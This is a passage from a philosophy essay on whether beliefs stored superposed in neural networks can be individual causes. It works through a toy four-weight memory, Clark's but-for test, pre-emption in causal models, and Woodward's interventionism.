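The separation was perfect because the two cues are at right angles (k₂·k₁ = 0). If the network's code for the train were (1, 0) instead, the rule for storing a fact would add [1, 0; 3, 0] to the weights, and the hotel cue would produce (3, 4) instead of (2, 1). The hotel answer would then include the whole train answer, (1, 3), because k₂·k₁ and k₂·k₂ would both be 1.

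| What the network stores | Weights | Reply to the hotel cue (1, 1) | Reply to the train cue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hotel only | [1, 1; 0.5, 0.5] | (2, 1) | (0, 0), for the cue (1, −1) |
| Both, train cue (1, −1) | [1.5, 0.5; 2, −1] | (2, 1) | (1, 3) |
| Both, train cue (1, 0), by simple addition | [2, 1; 3.5, 0.5] | (3, 4) | (2, 3.5) |
| Both, train cue (1, 0), with errors corrected | [1, 1; 3, −2] | (2, 1) | (1, 3) |

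Many cases fall between these two. With a train cue of (1, −0.8), for example, about an eighth of the train answer leaks into the reply about the hotel, which comes out as roughly (2.12, 1.37). Separation of roles is therefore a matter of degree. Two facts in the same weights may have completely separate effects, nearly separate effects, or effects so mixed that neither is any use without the other, and we can't tell which just from knowing that they share weights.

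Two facts with overlapping cues can still be recalled exactly and removed separately if learning has compensated for the overlap, as the last row of the table shows. Simple addition does not compensate for it, but a network that keeps adjusting its weights until both answers are right, as backpropagation tries to do, can arrive at [1, 1; 3, −2], which gives both replies exactly. Subtracting [1, −1; 3, −3] from these weights removes the train fact alone, and the hotel cue still produces (2, 1).

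Compensation stops working when there are too many facts. With two input units, any third cue is a combination of the first two, so the network's outputs for those two determine its output for the third. In the original memory, the cue (2, 0) is the sum of the hotel and train cues, so it produces (3, 4) even if the network was never trained on it. If the correct output is anything else, the network can learn it only by getting one of the earlier ones wrong. A network with a thousand input units can store facts for a thousand independent cues, and for many more that overlap only slightly, but past a certain point every new fact slightly alters the outputs for some old ones.

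Commonsense psychology can tolerate some disturbance among memories. Egan's point about Henry was that nobody forgets exactly one thing. People also half-remember things, confuse one hotel with another, and are reminded of a holiday by a question about trains. But commonsense psychology could not tolerate a memory in which every item affected every other. Whether a given memory is like that depends on how its cues overlap and how it learned, and Ramsey and colleagues measured neither in Network A.

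### Is the memory truly distributed?

Ramsey's dilemma applies well to this example. We can describe an input by half the sum and half the difference of the two input units' activations, instead of by the activations themselves. The hotel cue (1, 1) then has a half-sum of 1 and a half-difference of 0, and the train cue has a half-sum of 0 and a half-difference of 1. The half-sum leads to the answer (2, 1), and the half-difference leads to the answer (1, 3). The memory now looks like a filing cabinet with one drawer for hotels and another for trains. Ramsey could say that the two facts have separate effects because they were never truly distributed, and only seemed so because the original description was poorly chosen.

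Citing Smolensky, Shea (2003) notes in *Empirical Lessons for Philosophical Theories of Mental Content* that if a network's units only add up their inputs, a suitable transformation will always replace its distributed representations with local ones while preserving its behaviour.

But both facts still depend on the same four connections under the new description. Cutting the first connection would make both answers wrong, with the hotel cue producing (0.5, 1) and the train cue (−0.5, 3). If "distributed" describes how a network's actual weights relate to what it stores, then the memory is distributed and its facts have separate roles, so the dilemma fails.

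Ramsey could define "truly distributed" more strictly, so that it covers only networks in which no redescription separates the facts. The dilemma would then be true by definition, but he would lose his original argument, which moved from the observation that every weight in Network A helps to store many propositions to the conclusion that no proposition has a role of its own. Under the stricter definition, that observation does not show that Network A is truly distributed. To show that, someone would have to rule out every redescription, which Ramsey and colleagues admitted they could not come close to doing.

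Forster and Saidel are therefore right on the general question. Ramsey may still be right about the particular network they built, since the four-weight memory proves nothing about that network's features. He is also right that separate roles require a difference somewhere. If the hotel and the train had the same cue, no learning rule could let the network use one fact without the other. In the four-weight memory, both cues use both input units, but they differ in whether the two activations have the same sign.

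### Where simple addition fails

In the four-weight memory, each fact contributes a definite amount to a reply, and the contributions add up. In most networks they don't simply add up, because a nonlinear function transforms each unit's total before the unit passes it on. The lie unit is an example. When the cue was halfway between hotel and train, neither the hotel's share nor the train's would have switched the unit on alone, but together they did. With a single unit like this at the end of the process, we can still say that the network used both facts. With many such units in several layers, a fact's effect in one layer depends on everything else arriving there, so a fact that makes no difference with one set of other inputs may make a large difference with another.

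Learning has the same complication. In the four-weight memory, the train fact adds the same amounts to the weights whatever the network has already learned. But backpropagation adjusts weights according to the network's current errors, so what a fact adds depends on what the network learned before it, and later training may change that contribution. "Dogs have fur" therefore has no fixed contribution to Network A's weights that someone could subtract to remove it.

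This removes the guarantee that roles will separate, but they still may, and the only way to find out in a large nonlinear network is to examine it. The philosopher Martin Davies provided one test in 1990, when he defined tacit knowledge of a rule as more than behaving as if one followed the rule, but less than having it written down inside. For example, a network that sorts pictures of cats from pictures of dogs may behave as if it followed the rule that pointy ears mean a cat, and equally as if it followed the rule that slitted pupils do. It has tacit knowledge of one of these rules only if some structure inside it that can be given a meaning causes it to get from the pictures to the answers. Davies thought that connectionist networks did not meet his conditions. In *What Do Large Language Models Know?*, Budding (2025) argues that features of language models' architecture allow them to,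 and cites experiments in which researchers changed a single stored fact as preliminary evidence that some models do.

The other difficulty arises even with four weights. The matrix W came from storing a hotel fact and a train fact, but storing two different facts would have produced the same matrix: the answer (1.5, 2) to the cue (1, 0), and the answer (0.5, −1) to the cue (0, 1). If the weights are divided this way, the reply to the hotel cue draws on both of these facts, since (1.5, 2) and (0.5, −1) add up to (2, 1). On the original division, the reply draws only on the hotel fact, and the weights alone give no reason to prefer either division.

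Nobody taught the network an answer to (0, 1), and the cues that have a meaning in its code are (1, 1) and (1, −1), so it is natural to prefer the division that matches the code and the training. But a network that acquired the same four weights by accident would give the same replies, and it would be odd if a network's history settled what causes its replies now. Causal abstraction may offer a better basis for choosing a division. It is a relation in which a simple causal model correctly predicts the effects of interventions on a more detailed system. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) uses this relation to explain what it takes for a network to compute with representations.

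### Clusters of activation as vehicles

Shea himself looks for the vehicles of content in activations. He starts from the fact, also noted by Ramsey and colleagues, that networks trained on the same task usually end up with very different weights. If these networks succeed for a common reason, that reason must show up in some description that ignores the details of the weights.

Each possible pattern of activation in a hidden layer is a point in a space with one dimension for each unit, as with Network A's four hidden units. When the trained network processes the training examples again, each example produces one of these points. Shea reports that the points for examples the network handles correctly often form fairly distinct clusters. He proposes that these clusters, and not the individual units, are the vehicles.

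Clusters matter to how the network works because the next layer receives only the hidden layer's activations. Nearby points give the next step similar inputs whatever the weights are, so only nearness in this space ensures similar processing. The network may also bring distant points together at a later step, and must do so at some stage to sort scattered inputs into the right groups. Clusters also help explain how a network handles examples outside its training set. A new example produces a new pattern of activation, but the pattern often falls in an existing cluster, and the network then processes it like the familiar examples in that cluster.

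Shea then assigns each cluster a content, which is the property that its examples share, that distinguishes them from examples in other clusters, and that is relevant to the network's task. NETtalk, a 1987 network that learned to turn written text into speech sounds, had separate clusters for vowels and consonants in its hidden layer, although its outputs were individual sounds. A network that Jeffrey Elman trained to predict the next word in a text grouped words into nouns and verbs, and nouns into living and non-living things. If a new example lands in the vowel cluster but is not a vowel, the network has misrepresented it.

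On Shea's account, networks with different weights, and even different numbers of units, can have the same clusters with the same contents. They may therefore share the kind of inner state that Ramsey and colleagues, in their argument for eliminativism, did not find by comparing weights. Shea also thinks that interpreting hidden units one at a time made networks look stranger than they are. A single unit often responds to a mixture of things that no ordinary person has a concept of, whereas the clusters researchers have found tend to correspond to familiar properties. Critics could object that researchers found familiar properties because they looked for them, and Shea agrees that only investigating more networks can settle the matter.

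The four-weight memory gives a rough picture of how this would work for Clouseau. Inputs close to the hotel cue, such as (1.1, 0.9) and (0.9, 1.1), produce (2.1, 1.3) and (1.9, 0.7), both near (2, 1). Inputs close to the train cue produce outputs near (1, 3). Both output units are active in both groups, so neither unit stands for the hotel or the train, but the two groups of outputs are far apart. If a hidden layer in Clouseau's head had clusters like these, the cluster its activity fell in when he heard the butler's story would show which belief was active.

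Clusters partly avoid the objection that activations do not last as beliefs do, because a cluster is a region and not an event. A trained network has all its clusters at once, even when it is processing nothing, in the sense that its weights already determine where each input would send it. But what lasts is a disposition to enter a certain region in response to a certain cue, which is close to what Block and Jackson suggested. Clusters make it easy to say how one such disposition can be active while another is idle, which was not easy in Ramsey and colleagues' reply to that suggestion. The disposition concerning the train is active when the layer's activity is in the train cluster, and idle when it is elsewhere.

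Clusters account for active beliefs better than the eliminativists allowed, but they account less well for standing beliefs. In Shea's account, a cluster always represents that the thing now presented to the network has some property, as in "this is a vowel". The cluster has no separate parts for the thing and the property, and Shea denies that the theory extends to conceptual thought. Clouseau's belief that the hotel is closed, however, is about a particular hotel, whether or not anybody has just mentioned it. Each belief may not have its own cluster, either. Network A only had to sort true propositions from false ones, and it might have done so with two clusters, so that "Dogs have fur" and "Fish have gills" shared the same vehicle.

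A layer can only be at one point at a time, so it cannot be in the hotel cluster and the train cluster together. Shea offers two versions of his proposal, and only the more modest one allows Clouseau to reason from both beliefs at once. In the radical version, only the cluster matters, not the exact pattern, much as a computer treats every voltage within a certain range as a 1. The mixed reply (1.5, 2), halfway between (2, 1) and (1, 3), would then belong to neither cluster and represent nothing. In the modest version, the centres of the clusters are the basic vehicles and every other pattern is a combination of them, so the mixed reply counts as half hotel and half train.

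Even that version has trouble when Clouseau remembers a bad dinner at the hotel while detecting the lie from his belief about the train. Both beliefs are active, and activity halfway between the two clusters would look the same whether he was using both beliefs or using one while the other merely crossed his mind. Telling these cases apart requires knowing what his conclusion depended on, which the position of the layer's activity does not settle.

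## Asking what would have happened without the belief

In a symposium with Stich, *Radical Ascent* (Clark and Stich, 1991), the philosopher Andy Clark offered a way to determine what Clouseau's conclusion depended on without finding either belief in his head. Clark accepted the principle of individual efficacy but denied that it requires functionally discrete beliefs. He held that a network could store all its information in an "inextricably mushy" way and there could still be a fact about which of its beliefs caused what.

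### The but-for test

Under Clark's test, a belief is a cause of an action if and only if the person would not have acted as she did without it. Lawyers call this the but-for test because they ask whether an injury would have happened but for the defendant's carelessness.

Stich illustrates Clark's version with someone who sees a car crash and dials 999, the British emergency number. She wouldn't have dialled if she hadn't seen the crash, but she would have dialled even if she hadn't believed that cats have fur. The test therefore gives the common-sense result that her belief about the crash caused the call and her belief about cats did not, and we can apply it without knowing how her brain stores either belief.

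The test works on the four-weight memory described earlier. After talk of trains, its lie unit switches on. If an experimenter subtracts the train fact from the weights and repeats the cue, the lie unit stays off. Subtracting the hotel fact instead makes no difference, so only the train fact was a cause of the conclusion. When the cue is halfway between the two, subtracting either fact brings the total below the lie unit's threshold, so both facts correctly count as causes under the test.

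The counterfactual about the crash supposes that the caller never saw it, but Clark's test supposes that she lacked the belief. Someone who never saw the crash would also have missed the smoke and the fright, and the fright alone might have made her call. A test of the belief should remove the belief and leave as much else as possible unchanged. The counterfactual about cats has a similar problem in a network with shared weights. If removing "cats have fur" also damaged what the network knows about emergencies, the network might no longer dial, and the test would count the belief about cats as a cause of the call. The four-weight memory avoids this problem because either of its two facts can be subtracted without damaging the other, but this isn't possible in every network.

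### What else a believer needs

The but-for test is easy to pass. If a thermostat hadn't registered that the room was cold, it wouldn't have turned on the heating, but few people would conclude that a belief caused it to do so. Clark therefore first asked whether something was a believer at all, and only then used counterfactuals to find out which of its beliefs caused what. In his view, a believer must have a conscious mental life and grasp the concepts in the beliefs that others truthfully ascribe to her.

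Clark made these conditions more specific in a later book, *Associative Engines*, which Stich reviewed. Clark held that anyone who grasps a concept must be able to judge that they misapplied it in the past, and must be capable of conscious experiences that involve it. He wanted to exclude cases such as a robot that looks up its response to every situation in an enormous table, or a human-looking body that Martians steer from far away, even though either might behave just like a person. Stich replied that he was fairly sure his cat could not judge that it had misapplied a concept, and that members of his family would vigorously reject the conclusion that the cat had no beliefs.

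Network A has no beliefs under Clark's conditions, so the but-for test has nothing to sort. In *Dealing in Futures*, Clark likewise considers a small network that distinguishes mines from rocks too limited to really believe that it has found a mine. But the conditions don't help with Clouseau. He is conscious and knows what hotels and trains are, whichever belief he reasoned from, so we have only the but-for test to choose between the beliefs.

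### Stich's objection

Stich argued that Clark's test gives the wrong answer about Clouseau. Suppose Clouseau detected the lie by reasoning from his belief about the train, while his belief about the hotel played no part. Without the train belief, he might have missed the lie, or he might have remembered that the hotel was closed and detected the lie that way. In the second case, Clark's test implies that the train belief was not a cause, even though Clouseau reasoned from it.

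Stich adds that the example is not unusual. People often have several beliefs that could lead them to the same conclusion, and several combinations of belief and desire that could lead them to the same decision. Ramsey and colleagues had already noticed this about Alice's trip to the office.

The four-weight memory gave the right answers only because it had no backup. Suppose we add one, so that if the lie unit stays off after the first cue, the network tries the other cue. After talk of trains, the network receives the train cue, recalls (1, 3) and switches on the lie unit as before, so the backup never runs. But when the experimenter subtracts the train fact, the train cue produces (0, 0), and the network tries the hotel cue, recalls (2, 1) and still switches on the lie unit. Under the test, the train fact is therefore a cause in the version without the backup but not in the version with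 it, even though both versions had the same weights and went through the same activations on the original occasion. It is hard to believe that a routine that never ran could determine whether the train fact was a cause.

This is a case of pre-emption, in which one cause produces the effect and another would have produced it otherwise. Stich calls the conclusion overdetermined, though philosophers often reserve that term for cases in which two sufficient causes both operate. The but-for test fails in those cases too. If Clouseau reasoned from both beliefs and either was enough, he would have reached his conclusion without the train belief and also without the hotel belief, so the test counts neither as a cause. When each belief would have replaced the other, the test gives this same result whether he reasoned from the train belief, the hotel belief or both.

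Clark could make only the weaker claim that passing the test is enough to make a belief a cause, while failing it shows nothing. Many philosophers accept this weaker claim, and Stich's objection does not refute it. But Clark would have to give up half of his own example, the claim that the belief about cats did not cause the phone call, because his only reason for it was that the belief failed the test.

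### Haybron's proto-account

Daniel Haybron built on Clark's proposal in *The causal and explanatory role of information stored in connectionist networks* (2000). According to the abstract on PhilArchive, he defends explaining what a distributed network does by citing selected items of the information stored in it. He argues that any problem with such explanations arises because the storage is superposed, not because it is distributed. Clark had also stressed superposition in *Superpositional connectionism* (1993), where he pointed out that clearly classical systems can also break concepts into fine-grained features, so distributed codes alone do not set connectionist networks apart.

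They are right to put the difficulty there, because shared weights make it unclear how to remove one item. Haybron develops a "proto-account" of causation in networks, based on Clark's, and concludes that even superposition does not undermine explanations that cite particular stored items. He also argues that these explanations are informative. If he is right, this is a good reply to anyone who thinks that in a network with shared weights every stored item causes everything or none causes anything. But Stich's objection applies even when items are stored separately, as in a filing cabinet with the hotel in one drawer and the train in another, so long as a clerk who found one drawer empty would open the other. An account that identifies causes by what the network would have done without an item therefore faces this problem even if it can handle shared weights. To meet the objection, it would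 need some way to distinguish the belief that caused the action from a belief that would have caused it if the first had been missing.

### Holding the idle belief idle

Philosophers of causation have developed a more promising treatment of pre-emption. *Mental Causation by Causal Modelling*, a chapter on whether mental events can have physical effects, introduces it with an example adapted from Christopher Hitchcock. An apprentice assassin shoots and kills a victim. An expert was standing by and would have fired if the apprentice had lost his nerve. The victim would have died even without the apprentice's shot, so the shot fails the but-for test. But if we hold fixed the fact that the expert did not fire, and imagine that the apprentice did not fire either, the victim survives. On this approach, one event causes another if the effect depends on it while certain other facts stay as they actually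 were.

Applying this to Clouseau takes a causal model, which is a set of variables with an equation for each. The equation for a variable gives the value it would have for any combination of values of the variables on the right-hand side. To find out what would have happened if a variable had been different, replace its equation with the new value, leave the other equations alone, and calculate. In the following model, each variable is 1 for yes and 0 for no:

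- T: Clouseau has the train belief.
- H: Clouseau has the hotel belief.
- A_T: the train belief comes into use.
- A_H: the hotel belief comes into use.
- I: Clouseau infers that the butler lied.

The equations are:

T = 1
H = 1
A_T = T
A_H = H and not A_T
I = A_T or A_H

The equation for A_H makes the hotel belief a backup, used only if the train belief is not. Since Clouseau has both beliefs, A_T is 1, A_H is 0 and I is 1. He has reasoned from the train belief and has not used the hotel belief. The table shows what happens when we remove one belief at a time.

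| Supposition | Held at its actual value | A_T | A_H | I |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both beliefs present | – | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| No train belief (T = 0) | nothing | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| No train belief (T = 0) | A_H = 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| No hotel belief (H = 0) | nothing | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| No hotel belief (H = 0) | A_T = 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Without the train belief, Clouseau still makes the inference, because he uses the hotel belief instead. This is Stich's objection expressed in equations. But if we keep the hotel belief idle, as it actually was, removing the train belief prevents the inference. Removing the hotel belief never prevents the inference, whichever other variables we hold at their actual values, because A_T remains 1, which is enough for the inference. The train belief was therefore a cause and the hotel belief was not, which agrees with common sense.

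David Lewis had an earlier method for such cases, which the chapter mentions but finds less intuitive. He looked for a chain of events in which each event depends on the one before. The victim's death depends on the apprentice's bullet being in the air, because by then the expert is no longer going to fire, and the bullet being in the air depends on the apprentice's shot. A similar chain for Clouseau would need a step after the train belief comes into use and before he reaches his conclusion, such as the thought that nobody could have arrived by that train. This step would have to come from the train belief and not the hotel belief, so Lewis's method also needs events inside Clouseau that belong to one belief.

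Holding variables at their actual values does not work when Clouseau reasons from both beliefs and either would be enough. In that case A_H = H, and A_T and A_H are both 1. Holding A_H at 1 guarantees the inference whether or not he has the train belief, so the train belief does not count as a cause. The same reasoning rules out the hotel belief. Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl's 2005 definition lets us set A_H to 0 instead. The inference then depends on T, and setting A_T to 0 likewise makes it depend on H, so both beliefs are causes.

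Without some restriction, this would also make the idle hotel belief a cause in the original case, since the inference depends on H if A_T is set to 0. Halpern and Pearl therefore also require that the inference still follow when the variables between the hotel belief and the inference take their actual values. With A_T set to 0 and A_H at its actual value of 0, there is no inference, so the hotel belief fails this requirement. Here, too, the definition gives the right answer only because the model records that the hotel belief was not in use.

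### Leaving out the events of use

An eliminativist will object that A_T and A_H assume what is in dispute, that one stored belief can be active while another is idle. So suppose we leave them out. Substituting their equations into the equation for I gives I = T or (H and not T), which is the same as

I = T or H.

The asymmetry is gone because Clouseau has both beliefs and would still draw the inference if he lost either one. Holding the other belief at its actual value doesn't make the inference depend on the one removed, because he has that other belief and it is enough for the inference. Halpern and Pearl's definition would now count both beliefs as causes, which is wrong if he reasoned only from his belief about the train.

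A better definition could not solve this problem, because the reduced model stays the same if we exchange T and H. Any rule that uses only the variables, their values and the equations must therefore treat both beliefs the same way. We would also get this model if the hotel belief had been the one in use and the train belief the backup, or if Clouseau had reasoned from both, because in each case he would miss the lie only if he lacked both beliefs. Clark's test relies on what Clouseau would have concluded with and without each belief, but even knowing all of this would not tell us which one he used.

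Putting back A_H alone is enough to repair the model. The equations are then A_H = H and not T, and I = T or A_H. Holding A_H at 0 makes the inference depend on T again, and it still does not depend on H. Putting back A_T alone doesn't restore the asymmetry, because the hotel belief itself then guarantees the inference. The model has to represent that the hotel belief can be present without being used.

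The repair therefore needs an event of a kind that the eliminativist denies, because a belief is functionally discrete only if it can be active or inert independently of other beliefs. Clark wanted individual beliefs to be efficacious without being functionally discrete, but his counterfactuals about having or lacking beliefs don't establish this when there is a backup. He later gave up individual efficacy. In a passage that Stich quotes from *Associative Engines*, Clark denies that commonsense psychology is committed to beliefs and desires being "straightforwardly causally potent".

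Eliminativism doesn't follow, because the repair requires the facts to be used in separate events but not to be stored separately. In the four-weight memory with a backup, T and H stand for whether the weights contain the train fact and the hotel fact. A_T is 1 if the output units recall (1, 3) at some point in the episode, and A_H is 1 if they recall (2, 1). Both recalls involve the same weights and units, but one can happen without the other. After talk of trains, an experimenter can subtract the train fact and block the second cue, so that the hotel fact stays idle as it did before. The lie unit then stays off. If the experimenter instead subtracts the hotel fact and blocks the second cue, the lie unit switches on. The causal model is therefore true of a network with superposed storage, and A_T and A_H correspond to events in it.

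The eliminativist is wrong to infer from shared storage that there are no separate events of use. Some networks may still lack such events. Imagine a network that takes in the butler's story and reaches a conclusion in a single step, with nothing in its activity that corresponds to using one belief without the other. The eliminativist could reasonably say that the question of which belief it used has no answer, though someone else might say that it used both. Finding out whether a network has separate events of use requires looking at its activity as well as its storage.

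### Timing and finer detail

There may be a way to restore the asymmetry without mentioning events inside the network. Clouseau's conclusion has a time, and it might have come later if he had needed the hotel belief. In the four-weight memory, the lie unit switches on after one recall when both facts are present and the trace is of trains. Without the train fact it switches on after two. Without the hotel fact it still switches on after one. If the outcome variable records the number of recalls, and not just whether the conclusion came, its equation is:

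- 1, if T;
- 2, if H and not T;
- never, if neither.

The outcome now depends on T and not on H. The two beliefs have different roles in this equation, so the symmetry argument doesn't apply. An eliminativist who rejects A_T and A_H has little reason to object to measuring time with a stopwatch.

But it is doubtful that changing the details of an outcome is the same as causing it. *Mental Causation by Causal Modelling* discusses an event that would still have happened, but slightly differently, without some earlier event. It describes the claim that the earlier event was a cause as plausible but not obvious. Suppose that the memory of his bad dinner at the hotel distracts Clouseau for a moment before he uses his belief about the train to catch the lie. Without the hotel belief he would have reached his conclusion sooner, so that belief affected the timing, but he did not reason from it. The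 method can also miss a belief that he did reason from. If the hotel belief would have led him to the conclusion just as quickly, removing the train belief would not change the timing.

Superposed storage makes the problem worse. When the two cues overlapped slightly, the train answer leaked into the reply to the hotel cue. With the train cue (1, −0.8), the leak raises the lie unit's total from 3 to about 3.49, and either total switches the unit on. The train fact therefore made no difference to whether the unit came on, but it did make a difference to the exact total, and would count as a cause if that were the outcome. In a large network with many overlapping items, removing almost any of them might change some output slightly. It would be absurd to conclude that a person's belief about cats caused her phone call because it changed some neuron's activity by a millionth.

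A coarse description of the outcome therefore hides the difference between the train belief and its backup, while a very fine one counts beliefs as causes even if they only slightly changed the result. An intermediate description might work for a particular network, but we would have to know which differences matter. For example, if Clouseau said "because there was no morning train", that would be much better evidence of which belief he used than a half-second delay, but he might have reasoned from the hotel and mentioned the train because it was easier to explain.

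### Measures of actual causation for networks

The methods so far come from small examples, often with variables that are either 0 or 1. In *What caused what?*, Albantakis, Marshall and colleagues (2017) object that researchers usually propose a definition that fits the known examples, then revise it when someone finds a new example that it gets wrong. This gives little reason to trust the latest definition when it is applied to a brain or an artificial neural network, where people may have no intuitions to check it against. Even a complete record of the parameters and states of AlphaGo, the network that beat human champions at the board game Go, would not automatically show what part of the position caused it to choose a particular move.

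Albantakis and colleagues start instead from general requirements on causation, which they adapt from integrated information theory, originally a theory of consciousness. Their framework covers systems whose elements have discrete states and change in steps. It allows a combination of elements to be a cause, which is necessary if a pattern across many units is to cause an inference. They consider all the states the system could have been in, whereas definitions like Halpern and Pearl's require finding one suitable contingency to hold fixed.

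Part of the method is easy to try on Clouseau. To find out how far the state of one element constrains what happens next, set that element to its actual state, set the other elements to each of their possible states in turn, and average the results with equal weight. In symbols, the probability of an outcome y given the element's state x is

π(y | x) = (1/N) Σ p(y | do(x, w)),

where w runs through the N possible states of the other elements, and "do" means that someone has set the elements to those states and not merely observed them there.

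In the last step of the model, from A_T and A_H to I, the inference follows in three of the four possible states, so its probability is 0.75 if neither variable is set. With A_T set to 1, the inference follows whether A_H is 0 or 1, so its probability is 1. With A_H set to 0, its actual value, the inference follows for one of the two values of A_T, so its probability is 0.5. The train belief was in use, which raised the probability of the inference from 0.75 to 1, while the hotel belief was idle, which lowered it from 0.75 to 0.5. This comparison favours the train belief and doesn't require choosing which variable to hold fixed.

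The 0.75 depends on treating all four states as equally likely. In one of them, both beliefs are in use, which never happens in this model because the hotel belief comes into use only when the train belief does not. Albantakis and colleagues weight the states equally to isolate what an element contributes by itself, regardless of how the other elements usually behave. This is reasonable, but it makes the strength of a cause depend partly on states the system would never enter on its own.

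The calculation doesn't favor either belief in the reduced model. The probability of the inference is 1 whether we set T to 1 or H to 1. Averaging over more states can't help, because the two beliefs are still interchangeable. The full model gives the same result if we skip the middle step and calculate directly from the stored beliefs to the inference. Albantakis and colleagues concentrate on causes one step before their effects, and they acknowledge that applying their method across several steps would ignore what actually happened in between. In Clouseau's case, only those intermediate events distinguish the belief he used from the one he didn't.

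Their framework also takes the causal network as given and assumes that it describes the system fully and accurately. In an artificial neural network, the obvious elements are the units, so the result would be that certain units in certain states caused the output. This account could be correct and complete without mentioning the train or the hotel. To learn from it which belief Clouseau used, we would need to know which units, in which states, amount to his using the train belief. Albantakis and colleagues leave for later work how far the causes they identify at one level of description carry over to another.

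## Beliefs as variables that can be intervened on

In *Making Things Happen* (2003), the philosopher James Woodward proposed that a cause is, roughly, something we could change in order to change something else. On this theory, called interventionism, the causes in a model can be beliefs and need not be units of a network. If changing only Clouseau's belief about the train would change his conclusion, then the belief is a cause of the conclusion, whatever the belief consists of.

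### What counts as an intervention

Most of the work in the theory goes into the words "and nothing else". Suppose an experimenter sets the dial of a barometer by hand, but looks up the air pressure first and sets the dial to match. Storms will still follow low readings, although the dial doesn't cause storms. Or suppose patients who take a useless drug recover faster because taking a pill encourages them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability* uses both examples to show why we need conditions on what counts as an intervention. If we want to know whether X causes Y, a change to X must meet four conditions:

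1. The change alone determines the value of X, which stops depending on its usual causes.
2. The change does not affect Y by a route that bypasses X, as the encouragement does.
3. Nothing that brings about the change also affects Y by a route that bypasses X, as the air pressure does.
4. The change leaves all other causes of Y as they were, except those that lie on the route from the change through X to Y.

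Woodward then defines a cause in terms of interventions, and Baumgartner quotes the definition in full in *Interventionism and Epiphenomenalism*. X is a direct cause of Y, relative to a chosen set of variables, if and only if some possible intervention on X would change Y, or the probability of Y, while we hold every other variable in the set fixed at some value. X is a contributing cause of Y if a chain of direct causes leads from X to Y, and some intervention on X would change Y while we hold fixed the variables not on the chain.

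The four conditions in this definition are themselves about causes, so the definition does not explain causation in non-causal terms. But we can check whether a change to X meets the conditions without already knowing whether X causes Y. People do this whenever they discover a cause by experiment.

The definition also doesn't require a mechanism, physical contact or a transfer of energy. A gardener's failure to water a plant can cause its death, although nothing passes from the gardener to the plant. The intervention doesn't have to be one that anyone could carry out, either. The moon's gravity counts as a cause of the tides because we can use physics to work out how the tides would differ if that gravity were different, even if there is no way to change it without also affecting the tides in some other way.

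Interventionism gives no support to the idea that a belief needs its own separate part to have effects, though much of the eliminativist case depends on that idea. A newspaper's editorial policy, for example, can change how people vote even though the policy isn't located in any particular room of the newspaper's building.

### One belief and one trip to the refrigerator

Raatikainen (2006), in *Mental Causation, Interventions, and Contrasts*, applies the interventionist theory of causation to a single belief. John badly wants a beer and walks to the refrigerator because he remembers putting a six-pack there. Suppose his roommate Peter had come in and said he had drunk all the beer. John would have stopped believing there was beer in the refrigerator and gone to the grocery store instead. If Peter's announcement is an intervention on the belief, then the belief was a cause of John's going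 to the refrigerator.

Raatikainen thinks that the announcement appears to meet all the conditions. It does so only if a good deal else is true.

| Condition | What it requires of Peter's announcement | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|
| Sole control of the belief | John believes Peter, whatever he remembers | John trusts his memory and goes to look |
| No other route to the action | The announcement affects where John goes only by changing his belief | John storms out because he is angry with Peter |
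| No shared cause | Peter's reason for speaking does not itself affect where John goes | Peter speaks up because a friend has just invited them both to the grocery |
| Other causes unchanged | John still wants beer and still believes that the grocery is open | Peter's confession puts John off beer |

Telling people things rarely meets the first condition strictly. John still remembers buying the beer, and his eyes still work, so his belief still depends on its usual causes. Telling him something better fits a weaker kind of intervention that Frederick Eberhardt and Richard Scheines call "soft", which adds an independent influence on a variable without cutting off the others, as when researchers give randomly chosen people extra income on top of their wages. Soft interventions can still reveal causes, so failing to meet the first condition strictly is not a serious problem for Raatikainen.

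More importantly, telling someone something usually replaces a belief rather than simply removing it. John ends up believing that the beer is gone, which is different from having no opinion. This is harmless in John's case, but it matters in Clouseau's. If someone tells Clouseau that the hotel was open all along, he loses one reason to think that the butler lied and gains some reason to think that the butler told the truth. He might then hesitate even if he had reasoned only from the train. His hesitation would show that his beliefs about the hotel can affect his verdict, but not that he had used the belief that the hotel was closed.

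### Causes that are not states of the brain

In *Interventionism for the Intentional Stance*, Eronen uses Woodward's theory to defend a view of belief derived from Daniel Dennett, on which someone has beliefs if others can reliably predict her behaviour by treating her as a rational agent. Critics complained that such beliefs could not cause anything, because they seemed to be only a useful way of describing behaviour whose real causes were in the brain. Eronen replies that something is a cause, in Woodward's sense, if it is clear what changing it would involve and the effect changes when it does. It does not have to be an identifiable state of the brain.

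In Eronen's example, Jim says he is going to get a cup of coffee, and Jane predicts that he will go to the kitchen, where there is a fresh pot. To predict Jim well, she must also know what he would do if he believed something else. If he thought the coffee was finished, he would probably go to the cafeteria. Jim's action therefore depends on his belief, and Eronen finds it very plausible that changing the belief would change the action.

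Jane's predictions are not enough to support the last step. People can predict storms with a barometer in many conditions, but moving its dial does not change the weather. Eronen claims only that beliefs of Dennett's kind could be causes, not that successful prediction guarantees causation. As evidence that psychologists do intervene on beliefs, he cites Elizabeth Loftus's misinformation experiments. In an experiment of this kind, people watch a video of a pickpocket in a black hat and later receive information that mentions a red hat. When asked about the theft, they say that the hat was red.

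Eronen argues that with random assignment, large enough groups and the usual precautions, the difference in what people say is probably due to the misinformation. This is right, but to show that the belief caused the difference, the misinformation must also work through the belief. Random assignment ensures that the two groups are alike beforehand, but it doesn't stop some people from saying "red" to please the experimenter while remembering black. That would break the second condition, as a placebo effect would. Researchers can test for this, for example by paying people for correct answers. The experiment therefore requires some way of telling a changed belief from a changed answer, though it requires no assumption about how the brain stores either.

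To explain in what sense such beliefs are real, Eronen compares them to the North Atlantic Oscillation, a pattern of pressure differences between Iceland and the Azores. The pattern depends on the motion of countless molecules in a way nobody could trace, but climate scientists consider it real because they can detect it by many independent methods. Beliefs would be real in the same way if independent methods of finding out what someone believes gave the same results. Eronen leaves the question of whether they do to future research.

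Rescorla (2018), in *An interventionist approach to psychological explanation*, defends a similar account of scientific psychology. On his view, psychologists explain what people think and do by saying how it would have differed if an intervention had changed certain factors, including psychological states. He prefers this account to the views that explanations must cite laws or that they must describe mechanisms. Many of his examples come from Bayesian theories of perception, which treat perceiving as combining sensory evidence with prior expectations.

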